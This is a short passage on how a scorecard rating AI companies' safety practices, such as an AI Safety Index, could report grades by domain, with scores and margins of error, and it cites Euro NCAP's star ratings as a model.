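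A profile of domain grades would preserve most of the order of companies. In 31 of the 36 possible pairs on the AI Safety Index, one company's letter grade is at least as high as the other's in every domain. The five exceptions, all among companies below the top three, are Meta paired with Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and xAI paired with Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Ranking the companies within these pairs requires a judgement about which domain matters more.

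A profile should give scores and margins of error as well as letter grades, because letter grades hide small differences. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both have a C+ for risk assessment, although OpenAI scored higher.

A profile of separate scores doesn't prevent manipulation or bad measurement, and newspapers can still average the scores themselves. Euro NCAP offers a reasonable compromise by giving each car an overall star rating that drivers can understand quickly and publishing the percentage for each area alongside it. An AI scorecard could likewise put companies into a few broad grades, with a minimum score for each part, and leave companies within the same grade unranked.
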